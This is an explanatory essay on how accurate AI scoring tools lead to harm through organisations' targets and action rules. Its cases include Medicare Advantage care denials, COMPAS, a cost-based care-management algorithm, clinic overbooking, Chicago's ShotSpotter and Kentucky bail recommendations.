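# How Accurate AI Systems Cause Harm Through the Organisations That Use Them

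## What these harms are and why model tests miss them

Hospitals, insurers, courts, welfare agencies and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help make decisions about people. The system produces an output, which may be a score, a ranking, a recommendation or a text, and the organisation acts on it through its own rules and staff. An accurate output can still lead to a harmful decision. Researchers who study such cases look for the cause in the goal the developers built the system for, the rule for acting on the output, the pressure on the staff who receive it, and how little the affected person can do about the decision.

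### One decision, from target to appeal

In 2019 Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin, was in a nursing home with a shattered shoulder. A private insurer, Security Health Plan, covered her under Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. Ross and Herman (2023) reported in the medical news outlet STAT that nH Predict, a program the contractor NaviHealth ran for the insurer, estimated she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days. On day 17 the insurer stopped paying. Her medical notes put her pain at the top of the scale, and she could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. She ran down her life savings while she fought the denial. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars.

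Most decisions that involve an AI system go through the same steps as Walter's. First, someone chose a target for the program to predict. The insurer wanted to know when she could safely go home, but that is hard to determine from a medical record, so the program predicted her length of stay from those of similar patients in a database of six million. A measurable substitute like this is called a proxy target. The program's output was 16.6 days. An organisation's rule for what happens at each score is its action rule, and under this insurer's rule, payment ended at about the predicted date. That timing suited the insurer, which receives a fixed monthly sum per member however much care the member needs (KFF Health News, *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*).

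The frontline worker between the prediction and the patient was a NaviHealth medical director. Two days before the denial, the director cited the predicted 16.6 days in asserting that Walter no longer met Medicare's criteria. Walter, the affected person, could appeal to the insurer, then to an outside review body, then to a judge. The decision could also affect later predictions, because NaviHealth builds its database from reports of how much care patients received. If a patient goes home because payment has stopped and that stay enters the database, the next prediction for a similar patient may be shorter.

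NaviHealth disputes part of this account. It told Ross and Herman that the tool is a guide for families and providers and plays no part in coverage decisions. It has published no study of the tool's accuracy, so the case is not proof that an accurate model did harm. But even if 16.6 days was exactly the right average for patients like Walter, a rule that ends payment on the predicted day would cut off everyone who needed longer, which would be about half of them if their stays were spread evenly around that average.

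### What the standard tests measure

Accuracy is how often, or how closely, outputs match what later happens. For predictions of hospital stays, one measure is the average difference in days between the predicted and actual length. Calibration applies to probabilities. Of the cases that a calibrated tool scores at 30%, about 30% turn out positive. A tool can be perfectly calibrated and still be no use to a judge, for example if it gives every defendant the average reoffending rate.

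Group fairness metrics compare figures like these between groups such as men and women or Black and White people. The best-known dispute about them concerns COMPAS, a risk score that US courts used in bail and sentencing. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that its false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders flagged as high risk, was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for White ones. Yet COMPAS did meet the calibration standard, as Narayanan (2025) notes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* Calibration can conflict with equal false positive rates. In an invented example of this conflict, a calibrated tool gives only two scores, 60% and 20%, and the court flags everyone who scores 60%.

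| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored 60% (flagged) | 50 | 20 |
| People scored 20% | 50 | 80 |
| People who reoffend | 30 + 10 = 40 | 12 + 16 = 28 |
| People who do not reoffend | 60 | 72 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| False positive rate | 20/60 = 33% | 8/72 = 11% |

A given score means the same thing in both groups, but a harmless member of group A is three times as likely to be flagged as a harmless member of group B.

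A court needs more than these two figures to decide what to do with someone the tool flags. Narayanan cites a survey in which the legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention before trial, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people who pose that much risk. Jailing everyone who scores 60% can therefore be wrong even if the score is perfectly calibrated.

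A compliance check compares a system and its paperwork with what a law or policy requires. In hiring, the familiar check is the bias audit, which looks for gaps between groups' scores. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, no vendor has ever let outsiders test whether the scores predict job performance. Employers also use these tools mostly to fill retail and call-centre jobs, and rarely to hire the kinds of engineers and psychologists who build them. The burden therefore falls on lower-paid people, which a fairness metric computed within one hiring system cannot measure. Audits and impact assessments happen mainly at the design stage. Explanations and appeals, which concern individual decisions once the system is running, have been much harder to win.

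In Walter's case, these tests would have covered the number 16.6 and perhaps the database behind it, but not the payment rule, the medical director's reasoning or the year of appeals.

### Unequal treatment, lost discretion, lost trust

Unequal treatment here means people with equal claims fare differently because of how an organisation uses an AI system's output. In 2016 Amazon used a data-driven system to choose which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery. The company said it based the choice on cost and efficiency, and it may well have judged both correctly. But White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a neighbourhood that qualified.

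Discretion is the frontline worker's real freedom to decide a case on its particulars. Workers can lose it through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. This bias produces errors of commission, where someone follows bad advice, and errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine did so, though the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would not. People tend to check an aid less after watching it perform well, so a more accurate model may get less scrutiny when it is wrong. Workers can also lose discretion without this bias if a manager penalises them for each override, meaning each decision that departs from the system's recommendation.

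Loss of trust means that the people an organisation serves or employs lose confidence in it. Ross and Herman describe the case of Holly Hennessy, whose mother broke a leg. The mother's insurer stopped paying shortly after the 15 days an algorithm had predicted for her recovery, which took nearly three months. The bill came to almost $40,000, and on appeal a judge ordered the insurer to pay it in full. When Hennessy turned 65, she still refused to buy a Medicare Advantage plan from a friend who sold them. One case cannot establish how common that reaction is.

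### Earlier work on bureaucracy and on abstraction

Concern about officials' discretion is older than machine learning. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that no legislature could write complete rules for teachers, police officers and caseworkers. They use their own judgment where the rules are incomplete, and their decisions become the policy for the people they deal with. In 2002 the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how software had taken over routine decisions about student grants and traffic fines, moving discretion from caseworkers to the people who designed the system. They called the result a system-level bureaucracy.

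The move matters most for unusual cases. Narayanan gives the example of Viana Ferguson, a Facebook content moderator who saw a photograph of a Black child among White relatives, captioned "a home is not a home without a pet". There was no animal in the photograph. Ferguson could not get the post taken down, apparently because the rules did not cover an insult that arose only from the picture and caption together. Narayanan also cites the computer scientists Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who observed that an official facing an unusual case can rethink what the policy means before deciding. A trained model applies the decision boundary it already has, sometimes with high confidence, and can change only after someone gives it feedback on the mistake.

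Andrew Selbst and colleagues brought this line of thought to computer science in 2019 by describing five "traps" that people can fall into when they study a model apart from its setting. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) defines each one. The framing trap is leaving out part of the system across which fairness has to hold; testing nH Predict without the payment rule would be an example. The portability trap is moving a tool to a setting it was not built for. The formalism trap is treating fairness as a formula, when it also depends on procedure and context and remains contested. The ripple effect trap is missing how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it. The solutionism trap is never asking whether the best answer might involve no technology.

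Fairness researchers can fall into the traps too. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) argues that they do so when they treat fairness and accuracy as a trade-off and calculate the best balance, because their equations leave out the social relations that made the outcomes unequal.

### What the record of AI incidents shows

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Hoffmann (2025) identified six recurring patterns in how AI causes harm. The study drew on the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of more than 1,200 reported incidents. CSET had already annotated over 200 of them, tracing the chain of events from deployment to harm in each. Three of the patterns involve intent: systems designed to harm, misuse by users, and attacks on the system. The other three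 are unintentional: AI failures (errors, malfunctions or biased output), failures of human oversight, and integration harm, in which a working system does damage because it is used in an unsuitable setting.

Chicago's gunshot detectors are an example of integration harm. A 2024 evaluation found that the system led to about 70 police dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers then took longer to set out for emergency calls and to reach them, and were less likely to make an arrest. Hoffmann gives NarxCare, which scores patients' risk of opioid misuse, as an example of failed oversight. Its vendor says that the score should only inform doctors' decisions. But many states require doctors to consult the program, and in some the police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors afraid for their licences therefore rely heavily on the score, and patients in real pain go without pain relief.

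The original incidents were not a random sample, and the database had since grown by more than half, so Hoffmann checked the six categories against 200 incidents drawn at random. An incident could fall into several categories. AI failures figured in 89 incidents, far more than any other category. On this evidence, integration harm and failed oversight are each much rarer than AI failures.

That ranking may be unreliable because the database depends on journalists, who favour striking and topical stories. Hoffmann expects it to under-represent integration harm in particular, and it leaves out harms that never take the form of a single event. Walter's case appears as one incident with one article attached, STAT's *Denied by AI* (2023). The entry's heading calls the prediction a "false diagnosis", which puts the fault in the model. Ross and Herman report that in 2022 alone, patients and providers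 filed nearly 150,000 requests to review Medicare Advantage denials, an unknown share of which followed an algorithm's estimate. Trends are also hard to interpret. Booth (2026) writes in TIME that reported incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October, but a count built from news coverage also rises when newspapers take more interest in AI.

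The line between the categories is also not always clear. Hoffmann classifies COMPAS as an AI failure because of its unequal error rates. An analyst who judged the tool by its calibration would say it worked, and would look for the harm in how courts used it.

Other researchers sort harm by what happens to people. In *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) reviewed 172 papers and frameworks and identified five themes: representational harm, allocative harm (who gets resources), unequal quality of service, harm between people, and harm to society at large. They point out that lists of system failures are of limited use in predicting who will be harmed. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) examined 499 reported incidents and found that in most of them the people harmed had not interacted with the system directly,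 so a test on users would miss them.

### Can a model be fair on its own?

Narayanan draws the most radical conclusion, that it is a category error to expect justice from an algorithm's statistical properties. Asking whether an algorithm is fair can mean asking about those properties, which are only loosely connected to what happens to people. It can also mean asking about the whole arrangement of organisation, staff, rules and affected people, which nobody can judge by inspecting one component.

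He supports it with a thought experiment. If ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, one could still object to jailing people for crimes they have not committed, or to a score that defendants can barely understand or challenge. There is also evidence from Kentucky, where introducing risk scores benefited White defendants more than Black ones. Within any one county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups. The gap arose because judges in mostly White rural counties relaxed their bail practice more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, and no test of the score itself could have found that. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026) likewise argues that defining fairness by the distribution of results hides the conditions that produced them, and it reports a call from the humanities to ask whether some systems should exist at all.

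One objection is that bad models also do harm, and that only model tests catch them. Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care for disabled people. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of recipients. Proper testing might have found the fault before a lawsuit did. The 89 failures in Hoffmann's sample also support this objection. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), which shares much of Narayanan's outlook, holds that technical and social components are equally involved in producing and preventing discrimination.

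Narayanan accepts much of this. He would keep the metrics as signs that something in the wider system may be discriminatory, but he objects to treating them as constraints to satisfy. He lists cases where scrutiny of the model led to a remedy, such as Amazon scrapping a résumé screener over gender bias. His complaint that nobody has shown hiring tools predict job performance is also about models. The reply is therefore a good reason to keep testing models, but it does not answer his claim that passing a test establishes very little.

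His own standard is much harder to apply. A developer can compute a false positive rate from past records before launch, but no one can see that rural judges respond to a score differently from urban ones until the judges are using it and someone compares the counties.

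## How the predicted quantity and the rule for acting on it produce unequal treatment

Before any judge or nurse sees a score, an organisation decides what the model will predict and what will happen to people at each score. Anyone with the right records can examine these two choices before launch, whereas nobody could have known in advance how Kentucky's rural judges would react to a risk tool.

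### A care programme that predicted cost

Health systems in the United States run care management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), examined one of the most widely used commercial tools for scoring patients' risk. They had access to the tool's inputs and scores, which outsiders rarely see, and to the patients' later medical records. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Each year the tool calculated a patient's risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, using data such as diagnoses,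 medications and costs, but not race. Under the hospital's rule for acting on the scores, patients in the top 3% were automatically put forward for the programme, and the doctors of other patients above the 55th percentile were asked to consider enrolling them.

The tool's stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs, but it predicted how much each person's care would cost in the coming year. Cost is an attractive proxy for need because sicker people generally cost more to treat, insurance claims record the amounts, and the programme was partly meant to save money. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools of this kind, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

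By that standard, the tool worked equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same scores. At the cut-off for automatic referral, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. The gap in diabetes alone implies a difference in death rates of about 30%.

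Both results hold because American healthcare spends less on a Black patient than on an equally sick White one. For the same number of chronic conditions, the difference was $1,801 a year, and everyone in the study had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues list several possible reasons, such as transport, jobs and childcare that make it hard to get to appointments, doctors' prejudices, and patients' mistrust of the health system. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts spending correctly will on average rank a Black patient below an equally sick White patient, so making the model more accurate would not have helped.

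### Changing the target

The researchers next trained three models of their own on the same data with the same method, changing only the target. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. For each model, they looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
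|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the predicted quantity from cost to illness nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the top-ranked group. The new group accounts for less of the spending that a programme might hope to reduce, but more of the illness that the programme was supposed to address.

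The paper also reports a larger change, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but it comes from a simulation that used no new model. In the original ranking, the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They made the swaps using illnesses recorded in the year the tool was meant to predict, which no hospital could have known beforehand. The 26.7% figure is therefore a better guide to what a new target can achieve.

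The doctors in this process could in principle have corrected the unequal treatment, because they could consider more than the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference well within chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, the company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million patients, and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer and the researchers then began an unpaid collaboration to build and later release a better version. The 2019 paper reports only the successful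 test and this plan, so it is not evidence that hospitals switched to the new version.

### What a better target leaves unsolved

Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that "label biases are fixable", where a label is the target a model learns from. Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan are much more pessimistic in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They use the term predictive optimisation for any system in which machine learning predicts an individual's future and an organisation uses the prediction to decide about that individual. They compiled 47 applications from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight closely, including COMPAS and Impact Pro. They identify Impact Pro, a product of the health company Optum, as the tool in the 2019 study. They still list its target as healthcare costs, but their source is that study, so the listing is not evidence about later versions.

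"Against Predictive Optimization" identifies seven recurring flaws, including the mismatch between target and goal. Another is that the data may come from places unlike the one where an organisation uses the tool. The Public Safety Assessment, a score for defendants awaiting trial, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions, and in some courts that use it violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those records. This is a calibration fault that a test on local data would catch. People also change their behaviour to suit the score. One proposal to allocate kidneys by predicted years of life after a transplant would have given patients less reason to look after their own kidneys, because someone whose kidneys failed young stood a better chance of a transplant. The other objections are that life outcomes are hard to predict, that statistical adjustments do not fix unequal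 performance between groups, that proper appeals use up the promised savings, and that a good prediction can still lead to a bad decision.

Wang and colleagues illustrate their argument with the fictional state of West Dakota, which abolishes its minimum driving age and licenses people by their predicted risk of an accident. Accidents are rare, so the developers train the model largely on speeding violations. The model links wealth and neighbourhood to risk, so families move house to improve their children's scores. Parents can no longer tell when a teenager will be allowed to drive. Most readers will think this a bad idea, but Wang and colleagues believe most real uses of such predictions are no better and that people have got used to them. They want organisations to treat every such system as illegitimate until its developer shows why it is not harmful.

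The deepest disagreement is over whether a prediction is enough to make a decision. In 2015 Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer argued that it often is. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because the umbrella has no effect on the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that their analysis turned up no real problem where a forecast alone was enough. Decisions about people tend to change what those people do. A judge who sets a high bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend may make reoffending more likely.

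The care programme is a good test of this dispute. The hospital wants to enrol the patients whom extra nursing will help most, so it would need to compare how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that this is a hard causal question. Health systems avoid it by assuming that the neediest patients benefit most. Predicting illness instead of cost gives a better measure of need, but the hospital would still be relying on that assumption. A man with six conditions and three attentive specialists may gain less from a nurse than a woman with two conditions who has stopped taking her insulin.

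Defenders of predictive systems can fairly point out that the alternatives also have flaws. Written eligibility rules often have vague goals and crude categories, and governments seldom test whether they work. Human judgement is inconsistent and can be prejudiced. Wang and colleagues accept that an ideal predictive system would avoid most of these problems, but they reply that officials could test their rules, and that a simple formula worked out by hand is often about as accurate as machine learning.

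I would not go as far as they do, at least for the care programme. It has few places, so somebody has to choose who gets them. Ranking patients by predicted illness looks better than the ranking by cost it was meant to replace, and better than what the doctors did with the cost scores. But the 84% improvement was calculated from past patients' records, and it measures only who would be chosen, not whether anyone would get healthier. The critics are right to put the burden of proving a health benefit on the developer.

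### Who waits in an overbooked clinic

An organisation can predict the very thing it cares about and still treat people unequally because of how it uses the prediction. Clinics lose money when patients miss appointments, and many therefore book two patients into some slots. Software predicts who is likely to miss an appointment, and the scheduler places those patients in the overbooked slots or right after them. The scheduler tries to minimise a weighted sum of the time patients wait, the time the doctor sits idle and the time the doctor works late. Booking the two patients least likely to come into the same slot keeps that sum low, since they seldom both arrive.

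*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2021) studied a large specialty clinic whose Black patients were more likely to miss appointments than its other patients. It showed that the best existing scheduling methods would make the Black patients wait about 30% longer.

A hypothetical clinic shows how accurate scores can still lead to unequal treatment. The clinic has two groups of 100 patients, and its scores correctly give each patient's risk of missing an appointment, which is either 40% or 5%. Group A has 40 high-risk patients, and group B has 10. The clinic books these 50 patients two to a slot. If both come, one of them, chosen at random, waits 20 minutes. Nobody else waits.

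Each high-risk patient has a 60% chance of coming, so when one comes, there is a 60% chance that the other patient in the pair also comes. If both come, each is equally likely to be the one who waits 20 minutes. The average wait for a high-risk patient who comes is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 × 20 = 6 minutes in either group. Any difference between the groups' average waits comes from the share of high-risk patients in each group.

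| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients who come | 40 × 0.6 = 24 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 |
| Low-risk patients who come | 60 × 0.95 = 57 | 90 × 0.95 = 85.5 |
| All who come | 81 | 91.5 |
| Total waiting time | 24 × 6 = 144 minutes | 6 × 6 = 36 minutes |
| Average wait per patient who comes | 144 ÷ 81 = 1.8 minutes | 36 ÷ 91.5 = 0.4 minutes |

Members of group A wait more than four times as long on average, although the clinic treats any two people with the same score alike. The ratio is larger than at the real clinic partly because low-risk patients in this example never wait. Only people who keep their appointments wait, even though the rule was designed to deal with people who miss theirs.

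Samorani and colleagues kept the predictions the same but changed the scheduler's objective. It now minimises the waiting time of the racial group that would wait longest, rather than the waiting time of all patients. This removed the disparity, and the new schedule was about as efficient as the ordinary one. They also tried methods that ignored race, but none was both fair and efficient.

The invented clinic can also narrow the gap in waiting between its two groups. Suppose it pairs each of group B's 10 high-risk patients with one from group A and, when both come, sees the group A patient first. The other 30 high-risk patients in group A form 15 pairs. Both members of a pair come 36% of the time, so group A now waits 15 × 0.36 × 20 = 108 minutes in total and group B waits 10 × 0.36 × 20 = 72. The average wait becomes 1.3 minutes in group A and 0.8 in group B. The number of slots and the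 total wait of 180 minutes stay the same. To close the gap completely without giving up any double bookings, the clinic would have to double-book some of group B's reliable patients. They would nearly always come, so total waiting would rise.

After the change, however, a high-risk patient from group B who attends waits 12 minutes on average, twice as long as before. In INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), a press release from the association that publishes the journal, Harris called the method "a rare win-win-win situation". She argued that existing systems penalise Black patients for problems beyond their control, such as transport. That is a good reason to change the rule, but "win-win-win" is a little generous. If the old schedule really had the lowest cost, shorter waits for one group must mean longer waits for others, or more idle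 time or overtime for doctors. The study found that this extra cost is small.

Ignoring race did not make either the ordinary schedule or the care programme's tool neutral, though some people will object to any rule that takes account of it. Samorani points out in *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling* that patients who have had long waits may miss more appointments, so the ordinary schedule may make its own problem worse.

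### More alerts than officers can answer

An action rule also takes up the time of whoever carries it out. Chicago's gunshot detection system, ShotSpotter, used microphones on buildings and streetlights, software that recognised gunfire, and human reviewers who checked each recording. By one estimate residents report only 12% of gunfire, so a detector that works well will create a lot of new police work. Chicago gave each alert the same priority as the most urgent 911 calls. Officers had to go at once and search the area within 25 metres for victims, witnesses and evidence.

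*The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2026) provides the detailed evidence for the slower responses that Hoffmann classed as integration harm. The city introduced the detectors in 12 of its 22 police districts, at different dates between January 2017 and May 2018, so the two economists could compare changes in response times in districts that had the system with changes in districts that did not. For calls unrelated to gunfire, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer, officers arrived 13% later, and the probability of an arrest fell by 9%. An earlier draft of the paper put the delays for urgent calls at about one minute for dispatch and two for arrival. Only about 3% of urgent calls led to an arrest before the change, so the fall in arrests is small in absolute terms.

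According to the draft, roughly three officers attended each of the 70 or so daily alerts and spent about 20 minutes on the scene, which adds up to about 75 hours of police time every day. The dispatch delay was 27% on days when a district had fewer officers than usual and 14% on better-staffed days. During the morning and early afternoon shift, which had the fewest alerts, officers arrived hardly any later than before. This pattern is easier to explain if the alerts were using up officers' time than if something unrelated changed in the districts.

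The data lacked arrival times for about 45% of calls, though dispatch times were complete. The estimates also became too imprecise to rely on when the economists left out the districts that never had the system.

The delays don't depend on false alarms, because an officer searching a street where someone really did fire a gun is just as unavailable to other callers. The vendor, now called SoundThinking, claims 97% accuracy, though Topper and Ferrazares note that nobody has tested the figure independently. The city had put the detectors in the districts with the most gun violence, so people there waited longer when they called about something else, while neighbouring districts showed no delay.

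Chicago switched the system off in September 2024. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* compared the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025. Response times for urgent calls fell by 2.36 minutes in areas that had had the sensors and by 1.10 minutes elsewhere. That fits the earlier study, but many other things changed in Chicago over the same period. Robert Vargas, the sociologist who led the work, told city council members that he had not meant to "establish definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026). SoundThinking, the vendor, objects in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that the analysis does not explain its methods and ignores the seasons. The analysis does account for the seasons, because it compares the same months of each year.

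The best case for ShotSpotter is that it may have saved lives. Hecke (2026), in *Study*, an article for the local news site CWB Chicago, describes a working paper on more than 41,000 shooting victims. The researchers compared shootings on either side of the borders between districts with and without the system. Victims on the ShotSpotter side were less likely to die. The difference would amount to about 49 deaths a year, but it could be due to chance. The researchers calculate that meeting the usual statistical standard would take about 87 years of Chicago data. They argue that a city cannot wait that long, or at least that it should not treat uncertainty as proof of failure. The contract cost about $9 million a year, and the federal government values preventing one death at $13.6 million, so preventing one death a year would cover the cost.

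Topper and Ferrazares found no significant change in gun arrests, solved gun crimes or gun victimisation. Both studies can be right, because police may reach wounded people sooner and everyone else later without preventing any shootings. The $9 million is only the price of the contract, so a full comparison would also have to include the harm from those later arrivals.

In November 2026 Chicagoans voted overwhelmingly to resume gunshot detection (CBS News, *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*). On 18 November the city council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a replacement contract or explain why none had been awarded (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). A more accurate detector would not by itself prevent the delays. Topper and Ferrazares recommend adding officers or relieving them of other duties,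 and the city could also reconsider whether every alert deserves the highest priority.

### The same score as help or as penalty

Wang and colleagues studied eight tools. Organisations use some of them to decide whom to help, and others to decide whom to restrict or investigate. Colleges use Navigate, which predicts who will drop out, to choose students for extra support. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a score to choose which families to investigate for child maltreatment. If both tools overstate the risk for some group, colleges give members of that group support they do not need, while the county investigates more of the group's innocent parents. If the tools understate the risk, students in the group miss support they need, while the county overlooks some of the group's children who are in danger.

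Mistakes in handing out help cause harm when places are scarce. Each place in the care programme that went to a healthier patient was unavailable to a sicker one. The sicker patient may never have learned that the programme existed, whereas a family under investigation knows about the investigation.

The same score can be used to help people or to burden them. Instead of double-booking everyone with a 40% risk of missing an appointment, the invented clinic could offer them a free ride. Then 40 people in group A and 10 in group B would get a ride, so the inequality would favour group A. The predictions would be no more accurate, and about 30 of the 50 people flagged would have come anyway. But those 30 would get a ride they didn't need instead of risking a 20-minute wait.

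The right cut-off also depends on these consequences. If a ride costs $20 and always gets the patient to an appointment worth $200, it pays for itself whenever the risk of a missed appointment is above 20 ÷ 200 = 10%. If the clinic is instead considering refusing to book risky patients, and turning away someone who would have come does three times as much harm as an empty slot, refusal makes sense only when the risk *p* is greater than 3 × (1 − *p*), which means above 75%. The clinic should therefore offer a ride to a patient with a 40% risk, but should not refuse to book them.

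A gunshot alert can both help and penalise people in the area where it sends police. Chicago's officers carry tourniquets and can treat a wounded person before the ambulance comes. Mayor Brandon Johnson, who ended the city's contract for the sensors, says they "overpolice communities without improving safety". If the reviewers classify more doubtful sounds as gunfire, officers will miss fewer victims but search more streets where nobody fired a gun. Other callers will also wait longer if the number of officers on duty stays the same.

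## How a recommendation changes who is blamed for a mistake

The clinic chose its cut-offs for offering a ride or refusing a booking based on how much each mistake would harm the clinic and its patients. A judge, doctor or caseworker who decides about one person also has to consider the consequences they would face for a mistake. A recommendation gives them information, but it can also change those consequences, because it is easier to excuse someone who followed official advice than someone who ignored it.

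### A judge's own cut-off

In August 2018 police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested Keith White on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White couldn't pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. McKay (2025) uses the case in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, to point out that a judge's mistake is visible when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble and come back for trial.

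We can calculate how this affects the judge's decisions. Let *p* be the chance that a defendant commits serious misconduct if released, *H* the harm to the judge from a visible mistake, and *D* the harm from a needless detention. Releasing the defendant has an expected harm of *p* × *H*, and detaining them has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *D*. The judge releases the defendant when release has the smaller expected harm, which happens when *p* is below *D* ÷ (*D* + *H*). With *D* = 1 and *H* = 9, the cut-off is 1 ÷ 10 = 0.10.

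Now suppose the judge receives an official recommendation to release and expects only half the blame if the defendant then commits a crime. *H* falls to 4.5 and the cut-off rises to 1 ÷ 5.5 = 0.18. Advice to detain can lower the cut-off if the judge expects twice the blame for ignoring it.

| | *H* | Cut-off | Defendant with a 7% risk | Defendant with a 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 9 | 0.10 | Released | Detained |
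| "Release" halves the blame | 4.5 | 0.18 | Released | Released |
| "Detain" doubles the blame | 18 | 0.05 | Detained | Detained |

The predicted risks are the same in every row.

### Kentucky adds advice to an existing score

Courts usually introduce a score and a recommendation together, which makes it hard to tell which one changed the judges' behaviour. Kentucky introduced them separately. By March 2011 court officers were scoring defendants with a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions. A pending case added seven points, for example, and a previous misdemeanour conviction added two. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. An officer then described the case over the phone to a judge, who decided within a few minutes. The officer could mention the risk level but not the points.

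Legislators passed a new law to reduce the number of people in custody. From 8 June 2011, it recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how risk was scored. Judges could still require money bail if they gave a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

Albright (2025) analysed about 131,000 bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013 in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Afterwards, that share rose by 15 percentage points, or about half, relative to high-risk defendants, whose treatment hardly changed.

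Albright also compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. Defendants with 13 points are much like those with 14, but after June 2011 only those with 13 came with a recommendation for leniency. Judges were then 12.7 percentage points more likely to be lenient just below the line than just above it. The recommendation cannot account for the whole gap, because judges also heard "moderate" instead of "high", and defendants just above the line more often had a previous felony conviction. Both of those differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points, so subtracting the old gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Only 16% of defendants with 14 points got a lenient decision, so this is an increase of about 40%.

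The law also required officers to include the risk level in the phone call, which had previously been optional, so some judges may have started using the prediction at the same time as the recommendation. Albright estimated how often judges had already been using it by comparing decisions on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. If judges respond to the label in the same way whenever they hear it, they were already using it in about 7.9 ÷ 9.9 = 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% puts the effect of the recommendation at between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a 30–40% rise in lenient decisions in marginal cases. McKay reports the uncorrected figure of 50%.

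One weakness of the estimate is that Albright had less than three months of data from before the law. The law, which was about 150 pages long, also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright left those offences out.

Even under the law, judges departed from the recommended decision for more than half of low- and moderate-risk defendants. The American Constitution Society (2018) calculated that full compliance would have raised the release rate for these defendants by 37 percentage points.

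### Is it really blame?

If the recommendation worked only by telling judges about risk, it should not have changed their decisions when they already knew the risk. Albright's most persuasive evidence that it did comes from people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, about 7% of cases. Any judge could tell without a checklist that these people were low risk, yet the share of lenient decisions for them also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

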